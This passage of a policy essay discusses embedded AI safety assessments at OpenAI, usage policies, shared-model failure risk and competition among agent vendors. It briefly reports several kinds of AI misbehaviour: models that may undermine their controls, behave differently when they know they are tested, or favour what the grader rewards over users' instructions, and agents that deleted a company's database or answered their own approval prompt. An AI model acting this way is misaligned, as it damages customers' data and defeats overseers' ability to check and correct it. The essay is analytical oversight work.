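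OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their projects are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception.

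Critics objected that the access fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

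The rules on publication matter as much as those on access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to accept it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. This conclusion seems right. Competition produced a matching promise more readily than matching access. Similarly, competing vendors can all advertise "human oversight" and mean different things by it.

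### What a small firm has in their place

A typical seed-stage startup has four employees, so six assessors would outnumber its staff. A small application-layer firm is more likely to have a certificate, questionnaires from a few customers, and whatever conditions its model provider and platform owners impose, though many have less.

Software firms may not need the same kind of inspection as frontier labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that labs need outside inspectors working inside them because some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. Tests of the finished model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. A software firm that rents a finished model has no training run to inspect. Its main risks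 come from the tools, permissions and approval rules it adds, and an outsider can test those in the finished product.

Two of Apollo Research's other concerns also apply to software firms. One is that safety often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether it monitors every deployment and how staff respond to warnings. Testing a ten-person vendor's product won't reveal whether anyone there reads the alerts at weekends.

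A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. A vendor's agent could therefore act more carefully in a trial than in a customer's live system. The vendor can't examine the inside of a rented model, so it has to rely on the lab or the lab's assessors to check for this.

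### Providers can set a floor

A model provider can impose the same rule on thousands of application-layer firms at once through its usage policy, which they must accept to use its models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit and insurance. A firm that used OpenAI's models to reject job applicants without human review would have broken that policy, even if its own customers wanted full automation.

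Such a rule is hard to enforce. The provider sees requests to its model but not what happens afterwards, which is why Anthropic's study of tool calls could only estimate how often a person was involved. A vendor could add an approval button that people click without reading the request and still appear to comply. Policies aimed at high-stakes decisions also don't cover many of the cases in earlier sections, such as routine refunds.

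Training the model to behave cautiously avoids some of these problems, because every copy of the model is then cautious. A model that asks before deleting data protects customers even if their vendor is careless. But this protection is imperfect. An agent running a frontier lab's model deleted PocketOS's database. Vendors can also bypass the protection, as VS Code's Autopilot does when it lets an agent answer its own question.

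Customers also limit how strict a provider's minimum safeguards can be. If one provider required approval for every refund and its rivals didn't, vendors of support agents could move to a rival or to an open-weight model. The provider would lose revenue, and the refunds would continue without approval. A requirement is easier to keep when it prevents something most vendors also want to avoid, such as deleting live data, or when several providers adopt it independently.

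### One fault in many products

Shared models can also spread a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure may fail at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 vendors each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If their failures are unrelated, about ten vendors fail each month, and 30 almost never fail in the same month. Now suppose they all rent the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each month that an update makes every agent fail. The average is still ten failures a month, but whenever one vendor fails, all 1,000 do. Over ten years, there is a 70% chance of at least one such month.

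A real update would fall somewhere between these extremes, because vendors give their agents different tools and instructions, and many combine several models, as Sierra and Intercom do. If an update made a model too prone to delete files, the change would do no damage in a product that can only read them. Narrow permissions therefore reduce shared failures as well as individual ones.

Recovery would be harder if many products failed at once, and harm that a single company could reverse might become permanent. Railway needed two days to restore PocketOS's data. If hundreds of companies had needed the same help that weekend, most would have had to wait.

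Shared models also have an advantage, because a provider that finds a fault can repair it once for all its customers, whereas 1,000 vendors with their own models would each have to find and fix their own faults. The advantage depends on someone noticing the fault quickly. A model that wrongly rejects one refund in 50 might do so in hundreds of products for months before anyone notices.

### What vendors ask labs to build

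Competition among application vendors also influences the labs. Vendors such as Decagon and Intercom test models themselves and can switch suppliers, so labs that want such customers have a reason to train models that finish long tasks, use tools well and rarely need help. Anthropic's September price cut, which mostly benefited customers running agents, suggests how much labs value this business.

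No study has measured how far vendors' demands change what labs train for, and labs would want capable agents for their own research anyway. But the possible effect is worrying. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour what the grader rewarded over users' instructions as reward-based training progressed. If labs rewarded models for settling cases without a person, which is what a resolution rate measures, models might learn to avoid handing a case over even when a user had asked for a person.

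Vendors could instead push for less autonomy by choosing models that stop when they should. Intercom promotes Apex partly on that ability. Labs would respond to this demand as readily as to any other if enough customers tested for it.

### Milder, but harder to watch

There is a strong case that competition among application vendors is milder than competition among frontier labs, if we consider one failure at a time. A vendor that gives its agent too much freedom might lose a customer's database or pay out wrong refunds, and other vendors can learn from the mistake. Grey and Segerie note that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. A careful vendor can also survive alongside careless ones, because it needs only enough customers who value its caution.

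One reason the contest among software firms may be harder to govern is that it involves many more companies. A regulator can name the frontier labs, and METR was able to include four leading AI developers in a single exercise. Nobody has a comparable list of firms that sell agents. Giving each of 1,000 vendors a six-person team, the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, would take 6,000 assessors, which is probably far more than the number of people with the right skills. Even much lighter inspections would reach most vendors only rarely.

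Labs are also more willing to ask for rules that bind their competitors. White reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in September to "pace the frontier" and later proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. One would expect this from a company caught in the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. Small vendors have less to gain from lobbying for a rule about refund approvals, and a rule with fixed costs would hurt them more than it would hurt their larger rivals.

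The two judgements are compatible, but each needs a qualification. The application contest stays mild only while agents' mistakes are reversible and don't all happen together. Both conditions become harder to meet as vendors that rely on the same few models gain wider permissions. There are too many vendors to watch closely, but most depend on a few model providers and business platforms, which a regulator can reach. The model providers, however, are competing in the more dangerous race themselves, so they may hesitate to enforce a rule that sends paying customers to a rival lab.
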